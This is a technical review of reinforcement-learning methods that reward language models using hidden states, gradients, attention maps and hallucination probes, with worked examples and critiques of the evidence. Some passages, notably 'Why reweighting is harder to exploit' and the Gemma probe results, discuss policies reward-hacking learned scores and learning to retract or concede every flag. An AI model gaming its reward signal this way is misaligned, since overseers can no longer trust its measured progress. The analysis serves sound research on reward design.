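Halving the weight removes three quarters of the gain, and moving down four layers removes almost as much. When a method works this much better at one setting than at neighbouring ones, part of the result may be due to a lucky run, as with the number of concepts in APRM. In the last row, pushing all the rollouts apart still improved on DAPO by 3.5 points, even though it is the opposite of what Hidden-Align does. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from an unlucky baseline run, or from an effect of the extra loss that is unrelated to alignment.

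The results for the other two policies are stronger evidence. The ablations varied the settings only at 4 billion parameters, and the same weight, layer and position then gave gains of 3.8 and 5.4 points at the other sizes. Both gains are far larger than the usual variation between GRPO runs. Repeating the 4-billion-parameter experiment with several seeds would show how much of the peak is due to chance.

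Hidden-Align requires some extra computation, although the paper describes it as requiring none. A group's rollouts often don't fit in memory together, so the procedure first runs all of them through the policy to collect their hidden states, then runs the correct ones through again to compute gradients.

### A reward and an auxiliary loss train different things

The flow-reward method and Hidden-Align both favour hidden states that resemble those of correct solutions, but they change the policy in different ways. A reward is a fixed number by the time it reaches the update. Ignoring clipping, a rollout y with advantage A changes the weights θ in the direction

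$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to y. The hidden states affect only the size and sign of A. The update makes the rollout's tokens more or less likely, but it has no information about how the hidden states would need to change to score better. Zhang and colleagues make sure of this by detaching the hidden states, which means that no gradient passes through them.

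Hidden-Align is an auxiliary loss, a second objective that the policy minimises directly. Its gradient passes through the hidden states into the weights that produced them:

$$-\lambda \sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\cos}}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial \theta}$$

where λ is the weight of 0.001. Suppose two correct rollouts have the hidden states (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The loss pushes the first state in the direction

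$$(0.6,\ 0.8) - 0.6\,(1,\ 0) = (0,\ 0.8)$$

which turns it towards the second. The policy can therefore reduce the loss while writing exactly the same text as before. The paper suggests that the subtracted term stops the states from collapsing to a single point, but it only removes the part of the push that would change the vector's length. The loss is lowest when all the states point in exactly the same direction.

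When similarity is used as a reward, training aims to raise it only by changing what the policy writes, and any change in the hidden states is a side effect. An auxiliary loss trains the hidden states directly to be more similar, so greater similarity isn't evidence of better reasoning. Only accuracy on new problems can show whether the change helped.

### Rewards from gradients and hidden-state dynamics

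*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares each correct rollout with an expert's written solution to the same problem. The comparison uses gradients, which describe how the policy would have to change to make a given text more likely. Computing a gradient for every weight would be slow, so the method computes it only for the final hidden states, multiplies it elementwise by those states, and averages over the tokens. A correct rollout earns a reward of 1, plus half the amount by which its cosine similarity to the expert solution exceeds the average for correct rollouts in its group. Across ten training runs and four competition benchmarks, average single-answer accuracy rose from 5.3% to 6.4% on Qwen3-4B-Base and from 5.9% to 7.1% on Qwen3-8B-Base. Each step took 8.3% longer on the larger model. The repeated runs make these gains more trustworthy than most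 in this area. But the method also uses expert solutions, which plain GRPO does not, and some of the benefit might come from simply training on them.

The gradient-norm reward needs neither expert solutions nor a verifier. In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) compute the gradient for all the weights on each answer and measure its norm, or overall size. A small norm means that training on the answer would barely change the policy. They multiply the norm by the square root of the answer's length, rank the eight answers to a problem, and assign evenly spaced rewards from +1 for the smallest value to −1 for the largest. The length correction is needed because answers of about 1,000 tokens have roughly half the raw norm of answers of 250 tokens. Without it, a 3-billion-parameter policy learned to write ever longer answers, and its accuracy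 on school mathematics fell to 0.08%. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the corrected reward averaged 69.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.1% for training with a verifier and 66.5% for self-certainty.

This reward has much in common with confidence rewards. Zheng and colleagues derive that a token's gradient in the output layer is its hidden state multiplied by the error in the predicted probabilities. Tokens that the policy predicted confidently therefore have small gradients. Wen and colleagues found that using the output layer alone gave 69.5%, almost the same as using all the weights. The ranking step also raised self-certainty's result to 68.0%. The signal tracked correctness early in training, when the top-ranked answers were right 70.5% of the time and the bottom-ranked ones 52.7%. Ten steps later, the gap had halved to 8.9 points.

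The master's thesis *Learning from Within* (Hajrullahu, 2025) rewarded the way hidden states change from layer to layer. The method averages an answer's hidden states at each layer, then measures how far this average moves between layers and how much that movement changes. It divides both by the distance between the first and last layers, so a winding path scores higher than a direct one. During ordinary training with a verifier, the score predicted correctness moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.72, 0.62 and 0.78 for Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. But it failed as the only reward, because it kept rising while accuracy collapsed in all three models. The AUROC fell to about 0.5 for the two smaller models, and the thesis gives both 0.59 and 0.81 for the largest. Accuracy collapsed partly because the models stopped putting their answers in the required box, so the checker marked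 them wrong.

### Correct but unusual solutions

Rewarding resemblance to known solutions could discourage correct answers that use a different method. The most direct evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who sorted correct rollouts for six problems by method. Similarity averaged 0.45 for rollouts that used the expert's method and 0.13 for those that used another. On one problem, about an equilateral triangle, the expert rotated complex numbers. Rollouts that did the same scored 0.52, while those that used distances between points scored 0.11.

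The effect on training depends on the other rollouts in the group. With the average similarities of 0.45 and 0.13, groups of four would get these results:

| Group | Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, two incorrect | Correct, expert's method | 1.08 | +1.08 |
| | Correct, other method | 1.00 | +0.92 |
| | Incorrect (both) | 0 | −1.00 |
| All four correct | Expert's method (both) | 1.08 | +1.00 |
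| | Other method (both) | 1.00 | −1.00 |

In the mixed group, the unusual solution loses little. When every rollout is correct, the rewards differ only in their small bonuses, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. The update then discourages the unusual solution as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer in the mixed group. Zheng and colleagues prove that a correct rollout never earns a lower reward than it would from the verifier alone, but its advantage can still be lower. Turning off the extra score when all the rollouts have the same outcome, as APRM does, would prevent this.

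Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that unusual correct solutions get a lower relative advantage, and they consider this desirable because the expert solutions tend to be concise and rely on theorems. Over training, the average similarity of correct rollouts rose from 0.10 to 0.42 and its spread narrowed, so the policy seems to have converged on the experts' methods. This didn't reduce the range of problems it could solve. On AIME 2026, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 27.7% to 29.7% for the smaller policy and from 33.8% to 36.5% for the larger one. However, these figures measure only correct answers, not the methods used to reach them, and an expert's usual method may not suit every new problem.

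The flow reward rescales errors within each rollout, so it is less likely to penalise an entire solution for being unusual. A solution that is unfamiliar throughout gets the same range of bonuses and penalties as a familiar one. An original step is more likely to be penalised in a mostly conventional solution, where it may have the largest error.

Hidden-Align applies its loss at a single token, and *Right Makes Might* argues that this leaves the variety of earlier reasoning unaffected. But the loss could still affect it, because the gradient changes weights that the policy uses at every token. The paper's policy solved more problems over repeated attempts, but these were sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which makes attempts similar, so the result is little evidence about variety. A better test would be to sort correct rollouts by method before and after training, as Zheng and colleagues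 did for their six problems.

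## Using attention to decide which tokens get the credit

APRM and the flow-reward method add a learned score to the verifier's judgement. Other methods keep that judgement unchanged and alter only how the training algorithm spreads it over the tokens of an answer. GRPO spreads it evenly, although some tokens presumably contributed more to the outcome than others. Working out each token's contribution is called credit assignment. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) points out that methods using attention or similar internal signals for credit assignment rely entirely on heuristics. The value of these methods therefore depends on whether attention identifies the important tokens.

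### Two measures of a token's role

Li and colleagues first sort attention heads by how far back they attend on average. They call the heads with the shortest reach (for example, the lowest 30%) local and those with the longest reach global, then average the attention maps within each group.

The local map gives the windowed average attention distance (WAAD), which measures how far back a token's attention reaches:

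$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^{\text{loc}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\;W)$$

The window W is 10, so anything further back counts as a distance of 10. Suppose a token puts 0.5 of its attention on the previous token, 0.3 on the token three places back and 0.2 on one 40 places back. Its WAAD is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.4. If the next token puts 0.9 on its neighbour and 0.1 on the token before that, its WAAD is 1.1. Drops like this are typical at the start of a phrase, because the model needs information from further back to begin a phrase but little context to continue it, as when it writes "way" after "by the".

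The global map gives the future attention influence (FAI), which measures how much attention a token receives later:

$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(s)} A^{\text{glob}}_{t,s}$$

Here 𝒯(s) is the set of tokens between 10 and 100 places after token s. Tokens with a high FAI are often definitions, intermediate results or decisions about how to proceed, and Li and colleagues call them anchors. They describe a pattern in which the model first attends to earlier context to write an introductory token, then writes an anchor. In 70 problems, 52.5% of FAI peaks coincided with or followed a WAAD peak, compared with 36.9% expected by chance, so the pattern is real, but almost half of the anchors don't fit it.

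Three weighting schemes use these measures. Each multiplies the advantage of selected tokens by up to 1.5 and leaves the rest unchanged:

| Scheme | Tokens that get extra weight |
|---|---|
| Local-chunk | Those with the largest change in WAAD from one token to the next |
| Global-anchor | The 40% with the highest FAI |
| Coupled | The same anchors, but some share part of their extra weight with an introductory token |

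The coupled scheme is meant for anchors that the preceding words nearly dictate. An update can do little at such a token because the model had few alternatives there. If the scheme passes half of the anchor's bonus to its introductory token, both tokens get a multiplier of 1.25.

Li and colleagues tested whether FAI finds influential tokens by replacing single tokens in answers to 70 mathematics problems. At each position, they forced the model to write one of its most probable candidates and let it finish the answer. They then measured the overlap between the new and old endings as the fraction of content words in either ending that appeared in both. The overlap averaged 0.534 after changes at high-FAI positions and 0.631 after changes at low-FAI positions. Changes at high-FAI positions had the larger effect in 87% of trials.

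This is good evidence that FAI has some connection with influence, but a number or an operator would probably score high on such a test because replacing it changes the calculation. Comparing tokens of the same type would show how much attention adds beyond token type. The test also measures changes in wording, whereas Zhang defines causal credit as the difference in expected reward between the original token and a stated alternative, starting from the same state and continuing in the same way. If continuations succeed 60% of the time after the original token and 40% after the alternative, the original has a credit of +0.2. A token that completely changes the wording of an answer still has zero credit if the expected reward stays the same.

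### Tracing attention from the question to the answer

WAAD and FAI measure a token's direct attention links, so an anchor can score highly even if it belongs to a line of reasoning that the model later abandons. FlowTracer, the method in Dong and colleagues' *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, counts only attention that eventually leads to the answer.

It averages the attention maps from the middle third of the network and treats them as a graph, with a link from each token to every later one. The strength of the link from token i to token k, W_ik, is the attention that k pays to i. Dong and colleagues then calculate each token's reach h, the total strength of all paths from it to the answer. An answer token has a reach of 1, and the algorithm works backwards from there:

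$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k)$$

Next, it reweights every link by the reach of the token it leads to:

$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

The new links out of each token add up to 1. Finally, the algorithm divides one unit of flow equally among the question tokens and sends it forwards:

$$f(k) = \sum_{i<k} f(i)\,W'_{ik}$$

Take a text with one question token, one useful token, one filler token and one answer token, in that order. Each row shows how much attention a token pays to earlier ones, and the rest of its attention goes to itself, which the graph ignores:

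| | Question | Useful | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.80 | | |
| Filler | 0.50 | 0.20 | |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Working backwards from the answer gives the reach of each token:

$$h_{\text{filler}} = 0.10 \times 1 = 0.10$$

$$h_{\text{useful}} = 0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.48 \times 1 = 0.50$$

$$h_{\text{question}} = 0.80 \times 0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.50$$

The question token's new links are 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 to the useful token, 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 to the filler and 0.1 directly to the answer. The useful token sends 0.02/0.50 = 0.04 to the filler and 0.96 to the answer. The filler sends everything to the answer. The flow is then:

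| Token | Flow in | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | 1.00 |
| Useful | 1 × 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Filler | 1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Answer | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.13 | 1.00 |

In the original map, the filler gets 37% of the total strength of the question token's outgoing links. After reweighting, it gets 10%, because the answer hardly draws on the filler.

FlowTracer multiplies the advantage by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the most flow, in both correct and incorrect rollouts. The whole procedure lengthens a training step by at most 4.5%.

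### Gains over GRPO

The two papers share several researchers and report identical GRPO baselines, so their results are directly comparable. These are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH500 and OlympiadBench:

| Policy and answer limit | GRPO | Random tokens | Coupled scheme | FlowTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1K tokens | 37.1% | 37.1% | 39.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1K tokens | 39.4% | 39.6% | 43.2% | 43.4% |
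| Qwen3-4B, 8K tokens | 44.8% | 44.7% | 47.3% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, 8K tokens | 50.3% | 50.9% | not reported | 52.5% |

The gains are between 2.1 and 4.0 points, but the tables in both papers give only one figure for each setting and don't show how much it would vary between training runs. Giving the extra weight to random tokens brought almost no gain, so the choice of tokens seems to matter. Both methods also beat GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines four numbers to reach a target. GRPO solved 52.6% of the puzzles, random weighting 55.0%, the coupled scheme 63.1% and FlowTracer 63.2%.

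FlowTracer's graph calculation adds surprisingly little to the simpler measures. It beats Dong and colleagues' attention baseline, whose scores match those of the local-chunk scheme in most settings, by up to 2.1 points. They leave out the coupled scheme, which FlowTracer beats by only 0.2 points at the shorter limit. Its 1.3-point lead at the longer limit is more promising but comes from a single comparison. FlowTracer's advantage over GRPO grew with answer length for the smaller policy, as Dong and colleagues say it does in general. For the larger policy, it fell from 4.0 points to 2.2.

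The results also depend heavily on the share of tokens selected. On Qwen3-8B with the shorter limit, the average accuracies were:

| Tokens with extra weight | Coupled scheme | FlowTracer |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 20% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Top 40% | 43.2% | 43.4% |
| Top 60% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Bottom 40% | 32.5% | 37.8% |

Selecting 20% or 60% of tokens loses most of the gain. Both methods peak at 40%, which makes luck less likely, but there is no clear reason for such a narrow optimum. A more cautious estimate of the benefit is about one point. The most convincing result is in the last row, where extra weight on the lowest-ranked tokens made the policy clearly worse than GRPO. With the coupled scheme, multiplying every token's advantage by 1.5 gave 39.8%, so a larger update alone doesn't explain the gains.

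Other researchers have also tested FlowTracer once, in the household simulation used by *AttnSR*. The policy trained with an adaptation of FlowTracer completed 262 of 274 tasks, compared with 250 for the PPO baseline and 266 for AttnSR's own method. Each figure comes from one training run, but it is encouraging that FlowTracer also worked with different code and a different kind of task.

### What the masking test shows

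Dong and colleagues also tested whether high-flow tokens influence the answer. They sampled responses to 500 school mathematics problems, cut each response at a random point, and masked 20% of the tokens before the cut so that later tokens could not attend to them. The model then wrote a new ending.

| Masked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% with the most flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
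| Random 20% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% with the least flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

Flow predicts which tokens the model needs to reproduce its answer. The differences are large, and random masking falls between the other two. But the effect on correctness is much smaller than the effect on the answer. In 31% of cases, the answer changed but its correctness didn't. These cases must have gone from one wrong answer to another, because a correct answer that changes becomes wrong.

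The published examples also suggest that masking high-flow tokens can damage the text as a whole. In one problem, Julie read 12 pages of a 120-page book yesterday and 24 today, and wants to read half of the remaining pages tomorrow. The model gave the correct answer, 42, both originally and with low-flow tokens masked. With high-flow tokens masked, it wrote that 120 pages were left and that the book's length "is not given", and it answered 120. In another example, about a man cycling to work, it wrote that he rides 25 times a day and gave its answer in miles instead of hours.

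This may be largely due to punctuation. High-flow tokens are mostly punctuation marks, line breaks, mathematical operators and repeated variable names, while ordinary nouns and verbs tend to have low flow. Models seem to collect information at the end of a clause and draw on it later, so masking these positions also removes that information. Dong and colleagues tested high-flow delimiters and high-flow content tokens separately. Giving extra weight only to the delimiters raised accuracy from 37.1% to 38.8%, about three quarters of the full gain, while giving it only to the content tokens raised accuracy to 37.6%.

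An obvious control is therefore to give extra weight to punctuation and line breaks without using attention. If that worked nearly as well, the attention maps would add little beyond locating the ends of clauses, which can be done with much less computation.

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, do almost the opposite. They told a model that a solution was either brilliant and correct or terrible and wrong, and measured how this changed the probability of each token in the solution. Of the tokens that changed noticeably under both descriptions, more than 90% moved in the same direction both times. The largest changes were at full stops and words such as "Therefore" and "Wait", while numbers and operators hardly changed. Their method gives the most sensitive tokens less credit while keeping the total credit the same, and it also does better than GRPO. FlowTracer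 would therefore give extra weight to some punctuation that this method gives less weight. Since both choices can improve accuracy, a gain is weak evidence that the favoured tokens contained the important reasoning.

In *VAttnPO*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter masking test on a model that answers questions about images. They ranked the tokens in a response by how much each attended to the image regions that the model attended to when given the correct answer. Masking the top tokens lowered the probability of the original answer more than masking random tokens or tokens at similar positions in the response. The comparison by position, which Dong and colleagues' test lacks, rules out the explanation that tokens near the end matter more because they are close to the answer.

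Even a perfect masking test would show only that the answer depends on a token, not that the token belongs to a good reasoning step. Suppose the model had miscalculated Julie's remaining pages as 120 − 36 = 74 and answered 37. The answer depends on this mistake, so masking the 74 would change it, and the 74 would probably have high flow. FlowTracer would rightly increase the penalty on the 74, but the correct 36 could also have high flow, and its penalty would increase just as much. In a correct rollout, a lucky guess that determined the answer would get extra reinforcement.

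Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't assess whether individual steps are correct. Dong and colleagues suggest combining FlowTracer with a process reward model for the same reason. The process reward model could determine whether the credit is positive or negative, while attention determined its size. The earlier dispute over whether attention explains a model's behaviour matters less here than for APRM, because these methods only need attention to rank tokens usefully.

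### Training the attention itself

FlowTracer uses attention maps but trains only token probabilities. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains the attention maps as well. The method is for models that answer questions about images and videos. These models commonly fail by missing the relevant part of the picture, and longer written reasoning does little to fix this.

For each generated token, the method takes the last layer's attention to all earlier positions, averaged over heads. Call this distribution p_old when the policy writes the answer and p_θ during the update. The method adds the following loss to GRPO's own:

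$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[A_t \cdot \mathrm{JSD}(p_\theta^t \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}^t)\big]$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. Suppose a token originally split its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two image regions, and earlier updates have changed the split to 0.5 and 0.5. The JSD is then about 0.05. With an advantage of +1, the loss is +0.05, and training lowers it by moving the attention back towards the original split. An advantage of −1 makes the loss −0.05, so training moves the attention further from it. This is an auxiliary loss, like Hidden-Align's, and *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) points out that such a term acts on attention directly.

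At the first update after sampling, p_θ and p_old are identical, so the gradient of the JSD between them is zero. The loss therefore has no effect until other updates have changed the attention. It then limits that change for successful answers and increases it for failed ones, but it doesn't indicate where the model should attend instead. It also applies the same advantage to every token's attention, so it doesn't identify which part of the image was useful.

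Li, Qu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 51,000 examples and tested it on eight image and seven video benchmarks. One image benchmark, MME, uses a different scale. The averages over the others are:

| Training | Images (7 benchmarks) | Videos (7 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 59.0% |
| GRPO | 61.7% | 59.5% |
| Reinforced Attention Learning | 64.7% | 60.8% |
| The same, without written reasoning | 63.2% | 60.9% |

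The method beat GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and on six of the seven video benchmarks. The largest gains were 4.7 points on V*, a test of finding small details in large images, and on ChartQA, a test of reading charts. But GRPO is a weak baseline for images because the model did worse after GRPO training than before it, so part of the gain may come from preventing that damage. Comparing the method with a loss that discourages all changes in attention, regardless of whether the answer is correct, would show how much the advantage contributes.

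The last row gives results for a version in which the model answers immediately. Li, Qu and colleagues take its good results as evidence for the attention loss, but they don't report results for GRPO without written reasoning. Some of these video questions may be easier to answer directly, since the untrained model also beat GRPO on several benchmarks.

### Why reweighting is harder to exploit

Han and colleagues add a learned score to each rollout. This gives the policy a second target for reward hacking, and a high enough score could outweigh the verifier. A multiplier between 1 and 1.5 can't outweigh the verifier, because it never changes the sign of an advantage and leaves an advantage of zero at zero, whatever the attention looks like.

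FlowTracer also selects the same share of tokens in every rollout. With 40% of the tokens weighted at 1.5 and the rest at 1, the average multiplier is always 1.2. A correct rollout therefore can't earn more total credit than another correct rollout by producing a particular attention pattern, because extra weight for one token leaves less for the others. VAttnPO similarly adds corrections that sum to zero over each response, which leaves the average advantage from the verifier unchanged. Unlike FlowTracer's multipliers, though, a correction can reverse the sign of a token's advantage if it is larger than that advantage. With VAttnPO, accuracy over six image benchmarks rose from 71.0% to 73.5%.

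AttnSR lies between reweighting and adding a learned score. It adds rewards to intermediate steps, which are positive if the final outcome was better than a running average and negative if it was worse. Their absolute values add up to at most 0.25. If the running average is 0.6, a successful attempt can gain at most 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 and a failed one can lose at most 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Attention therefore can't make failure more rewarding than success, although, according to AttnSR, the additions do change what the policy is optimising.

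Reweighting can still reinforce useless text, though the risk is smaller. Whether a token gets extra weight depends on what the policy writes afterwards, which can differ between correct and incorrect rollouts. If a phrase appears equally often in both and has no effect on the outcome, GRPO's updates to it cancel out on average when the advantages are +1 and −1. But if later tokens attend to the phrase only in correct rollouts, its advantages become, say, +1.5 and −1. The average is then +0.25, so training makes the phrase more common even though it doesn't help.

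Such a bias could change the policy's style, and careless weighting can considerably reduce accuracy. On Qwen3-4B, raising FlowTracer's multiplier from 1.5 to 2 reduced accuracy from 39.4% to 33.3%, below plain GRPO. Using the raw flow values as weights reduced it to 28.7%. These training failures don't require the policy to find answers that fool a scorer, and the verifier is still the main target for reward hacking.

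## Probe rewards for factual claims that are costly to check

Attention weighting relies on a verifier program to decide whether a rollout gets credit or blame, but no such program exists for long factual answers. The answers in Prasad and colleagues' experiments contain about 65 checkable claims each, and checking them takes a strong language model with web search. Their feature-reward method uses such a model to label training data for probes, which then supply the reward. The aim is to reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims that a model states as fact.

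### From a flagged claim to a reward

The policy is Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. It answers prompts from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as biography, law and medicine. In one published example, the policy wrote that the baseball player Babe Ruth was a 12-time World Series champion.

A localization probe first finds where the claim begins and ends. It is a small four-layer transformer that uses hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma's 48 to predict whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. A classification probe then uses the claim's hidden states from layers 20 and 30 to estimate the probability that the claim is false. It is an attention probe that weights the tokens as R2M's cross-attention does, except that its query is learned and stays the same for every text. The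 probe has 16 heads, and a final linear layer turns their outputs into the probability.

If the probability is at least 0.7, the policy receives the claim again in a separate prompt and must maintain, retract or correct it. Here it corrected the claim, accurately writing that Ruth won seven titles, all as a player. A retraction would only have withdrawn the number. Prasad and colleagues call these responses interventions, and the policy writes 32 of them for each flagged claim during training.

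Two more attention probes grade the interventions. One estimates the probability that a correction fixed the mistake without adding another, and the other the probability that a retraction withdrew the right thing. A frozen copy of Gemma also checks the text of each intervention. Illegible or badly formatted ones get −0.2, and vague ones get 0. If p is the probe's estimate, the rewards for the rest are:

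$$r_{\text{correct}} = \mathrm{clip}(p,\ 0.1,\ 0.95)$$

$$r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65 \times \mathrm{clip}(p - \lambda,\ 0.1,\ 0.95)$$

The clip function limits a value to the given range. A correction that fails a stricter check on precision can earn at most 0.65. The penalty λ starts at 0 and rises when retractions make up more than 40% of interventions. If they make up 70%, for example, λ rises by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.06 in one step.

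Suppose λ is 0.1 and the policy writes four interventions on the Babe Ruth claim:

| Intervention | Probe estimate | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the number to seven | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.31 |
| Corrects it to "fewer than ten" | 0.90 | 0.65 (capped) | +0.16 |
| Retracts the number | 0.90 | 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52 | +0.03 |
| Maintains the claim | not used | 0 | −0.49 |

Dividing the last column by the standard deviation for the whole batch gives the advantages. Training rewards only the interventions, so it never directly rewards the policy for getting a claim right the first time.

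### Labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro

All four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger Google model. It extracted about 5 million claims from 77,000 answers that Gemma wrote before training, and checked each claim twice with web search. It found 65.5% of the claims supported and 22.9% unsupported. The other 11.6% had too little evidence or conflicting verdicts.

Gemma then wrote an intervention for each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the mistake, while 69.4% of the retractions succeeded. Retracting is therefore much safer for the policy, which explains why the reward formula gives less reward for it.

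The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out answers. Prasad and colleagues also found the probes well calibrated. If a probe is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a 0.7 probability of being false are false. The method uses these probabilities directly as rewards, so calibration matters more here than for APRM, whose scores only have to rank rollouts.

In practice, the classification probe has to use the localization probe's claim boundaries instead of Gemini's. On answers from the trained policy, 88% of flagged claims were hallucinations, and the two probes together caught 61% of all hallucinations, so the other 39% never reach the intervention stage.

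### Where the 58% reduction comes from

After 360 training steps, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test prompts. It runs the probes while the policy writes, inserts each correction or retraction into the answer, and lets the policy continue from there. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 interventions. The system chooses the most common action among them, then uses the probes to pick the best intervention with that action.

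Before training, Gemma made 17.5 unsupported claims per answer. The trained policy made 15.8 without any help from the probes, a reduction of 10%. With interventions inserted, it made 9.6, a further reduction of 35 percentage points, because the policy made fewer false claims after seeing its earlier ones corrected. The interventions resolved about three of these 9.6 but wrongly disputed 0.9 true claims, which left 7.4 errors per answer and reduced the total by another 13 points.

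The per-seed results also make it possible to separate the effect of training from the effect of the probes. With one intervention per flagged claim, the overall reductions are:

| How the probes are used | Untrained Gemma | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 10% |
| Interventions recorded separately | 6% | 31% |
| Interventions inserted into the answer | 31% | 57% |

Running the probes alongside the untrained model achieves more than half of the final reduction, and training adds about 26 points. Someone who downloaded only the trained policy, without the probes, would get a 10% reduction. Choosing among 32 interventions instead of writing one raises the reduction by only one point, from 57% to 58%, and requires roughly 36,000 tokens per answer at about 180 tokens per intervention.

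These results are averages over three training seeds, so they are more reliable than most results for internal rewards, which come from single runs. However, Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. If it consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes can learn the mistake and reward the policy for it, and the evaluation will count it as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels by hand but give no error rate. Having a model from another company also grade the answers would be a useful check.

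### What the policy learned

The results at intermediate steps show a less steady improvement than the final figures suggest. These are averages over the three seeds, with one intervention per flagged claim and nothing inserted into the answer:

| Training step | Hallucinations fixed | Hallucinations retracted | True claims maintained | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% | 17.5 |
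| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% | 17.5 |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 0.3% | 17.3 |
| 180 | 12% | 32% | 0.7% | 16.5 |
| 360 | 16% | 36% | 0% | 15.8 |

The second and third columns show the share of hallucinations that the probes flagged, and the fourth shows the share of true claims that they flagged by mistake.

By step 60, the policy had learned to retract almost everything. It resolved 53% of flagged hallucinations, about as many as at the end of training, but corrected hardly any. The later steps mainly replaced retractions with corrections, which are more useful to a reader, because the penalty on retractions rose and the policy slowly got better at correcting. Those steps also produced the whole 10% reduction in the policy's ordinary answers, even though no reward applied to those answers directly.

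The policy also stopped defending true claims that were flagged by mistake. It maintained 37% of them before training and almost none afterwards. This follows from the reward, which is always 0 for maintaining a claim, even a true one. The graded interventions used to train the reward probes also contained no true claims. The policy so learned to treat every flag as correct, and its accuracy on true claims now depends entirely on the classification probe. Rewarding it for maintaining true claims would require a reliable signal for when a flag is wrong, perhaps from occasional checks by Gemini.

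Some published interventions show other weaknesses. In one answer, the policy invented the people and company involved in *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real Supreme Court tax case. Its retraction then said the case did not seem to exist, and Gemini correctly graded this as a failure. In another intervention, the policy replaced an invented road accident with a general statement about blood loss, and Gemini graded the error as fixed. The new statement was true and probably an improvement, but the change is closer to a retraction than to a correction.

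### Cost and alternative rewards

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 steps would have cost at least $344,064, assuming 32,768 interventions per step and $35 per thousand web searches. Computing the probe rewards took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs and cost $3,818, about a ninetieth as much per intervention.

That comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the training data. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded roughly 660,000 interventions. At the same search price, this would cost about $58,000. Including that cost reduces the saving on a single run from 90-fold to between five- and sixfold. The labels are a one-time cost, though, so the saving grows if developers reuse the probes for longer training, for repeated runs or while the model is in use.

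An alternative that takes fewer resources is to have Gemma score its own interventions in text from 1 to 10. Prasad and colleagues tested this by sampling up to 256 interventions per hallucination from the untrained model. A single intervention succeeded 17% of the time. Choosing among 256 with Gemma's scores raised this to 22%, and choosing with the probes raised it nearly 15 points further. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's scores hallucinated more than before.

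Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations contain a good ranking of interventions that the model can't express when asked. They suggest that its mechanisms for checking facts may be poorly connected to those that produce its output. But the probes had learned from hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while the text judge had no training for the task. Fine-tuning Gemma as a text judge on the same grades would be a fairer comparison. When Guo and colleagues made this kind of comparison for SWIFT, fine-tuning removed most of the advantage of using hidden states on one benchmark but not on others.

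Another option is to train the model to imitate good interventions, without reinforcement learning. The reported training length implies about 176,000 examples, which matches the number of interventions that Gemini graded as successful. With interventions inserted, the imitation-trained model reduced hallucinations by 39.4%, compared with 57% for the policy trained on probe rewards. The imitation-trained model's ordinary answers contained no fewer hallucinations than before. This baseline has only one seed, but the gap is large and suggests that the policy learns more from being rewarded for new attempts than from imitating earlier successful interventions.

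### Side effects

Rewards for avoiding unsupported claims can lead a policy to hallucinate less simply by making fewer claims, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Refuse to Richness*. That didn't happen here, as the trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer on its own, compared with 63.6 before training. With interventions inserted, the number fell to about 59. Gemini compared 999 pairs of answers from before and after training, without inserted interventions, and preferred the trained policy's answer in 508.

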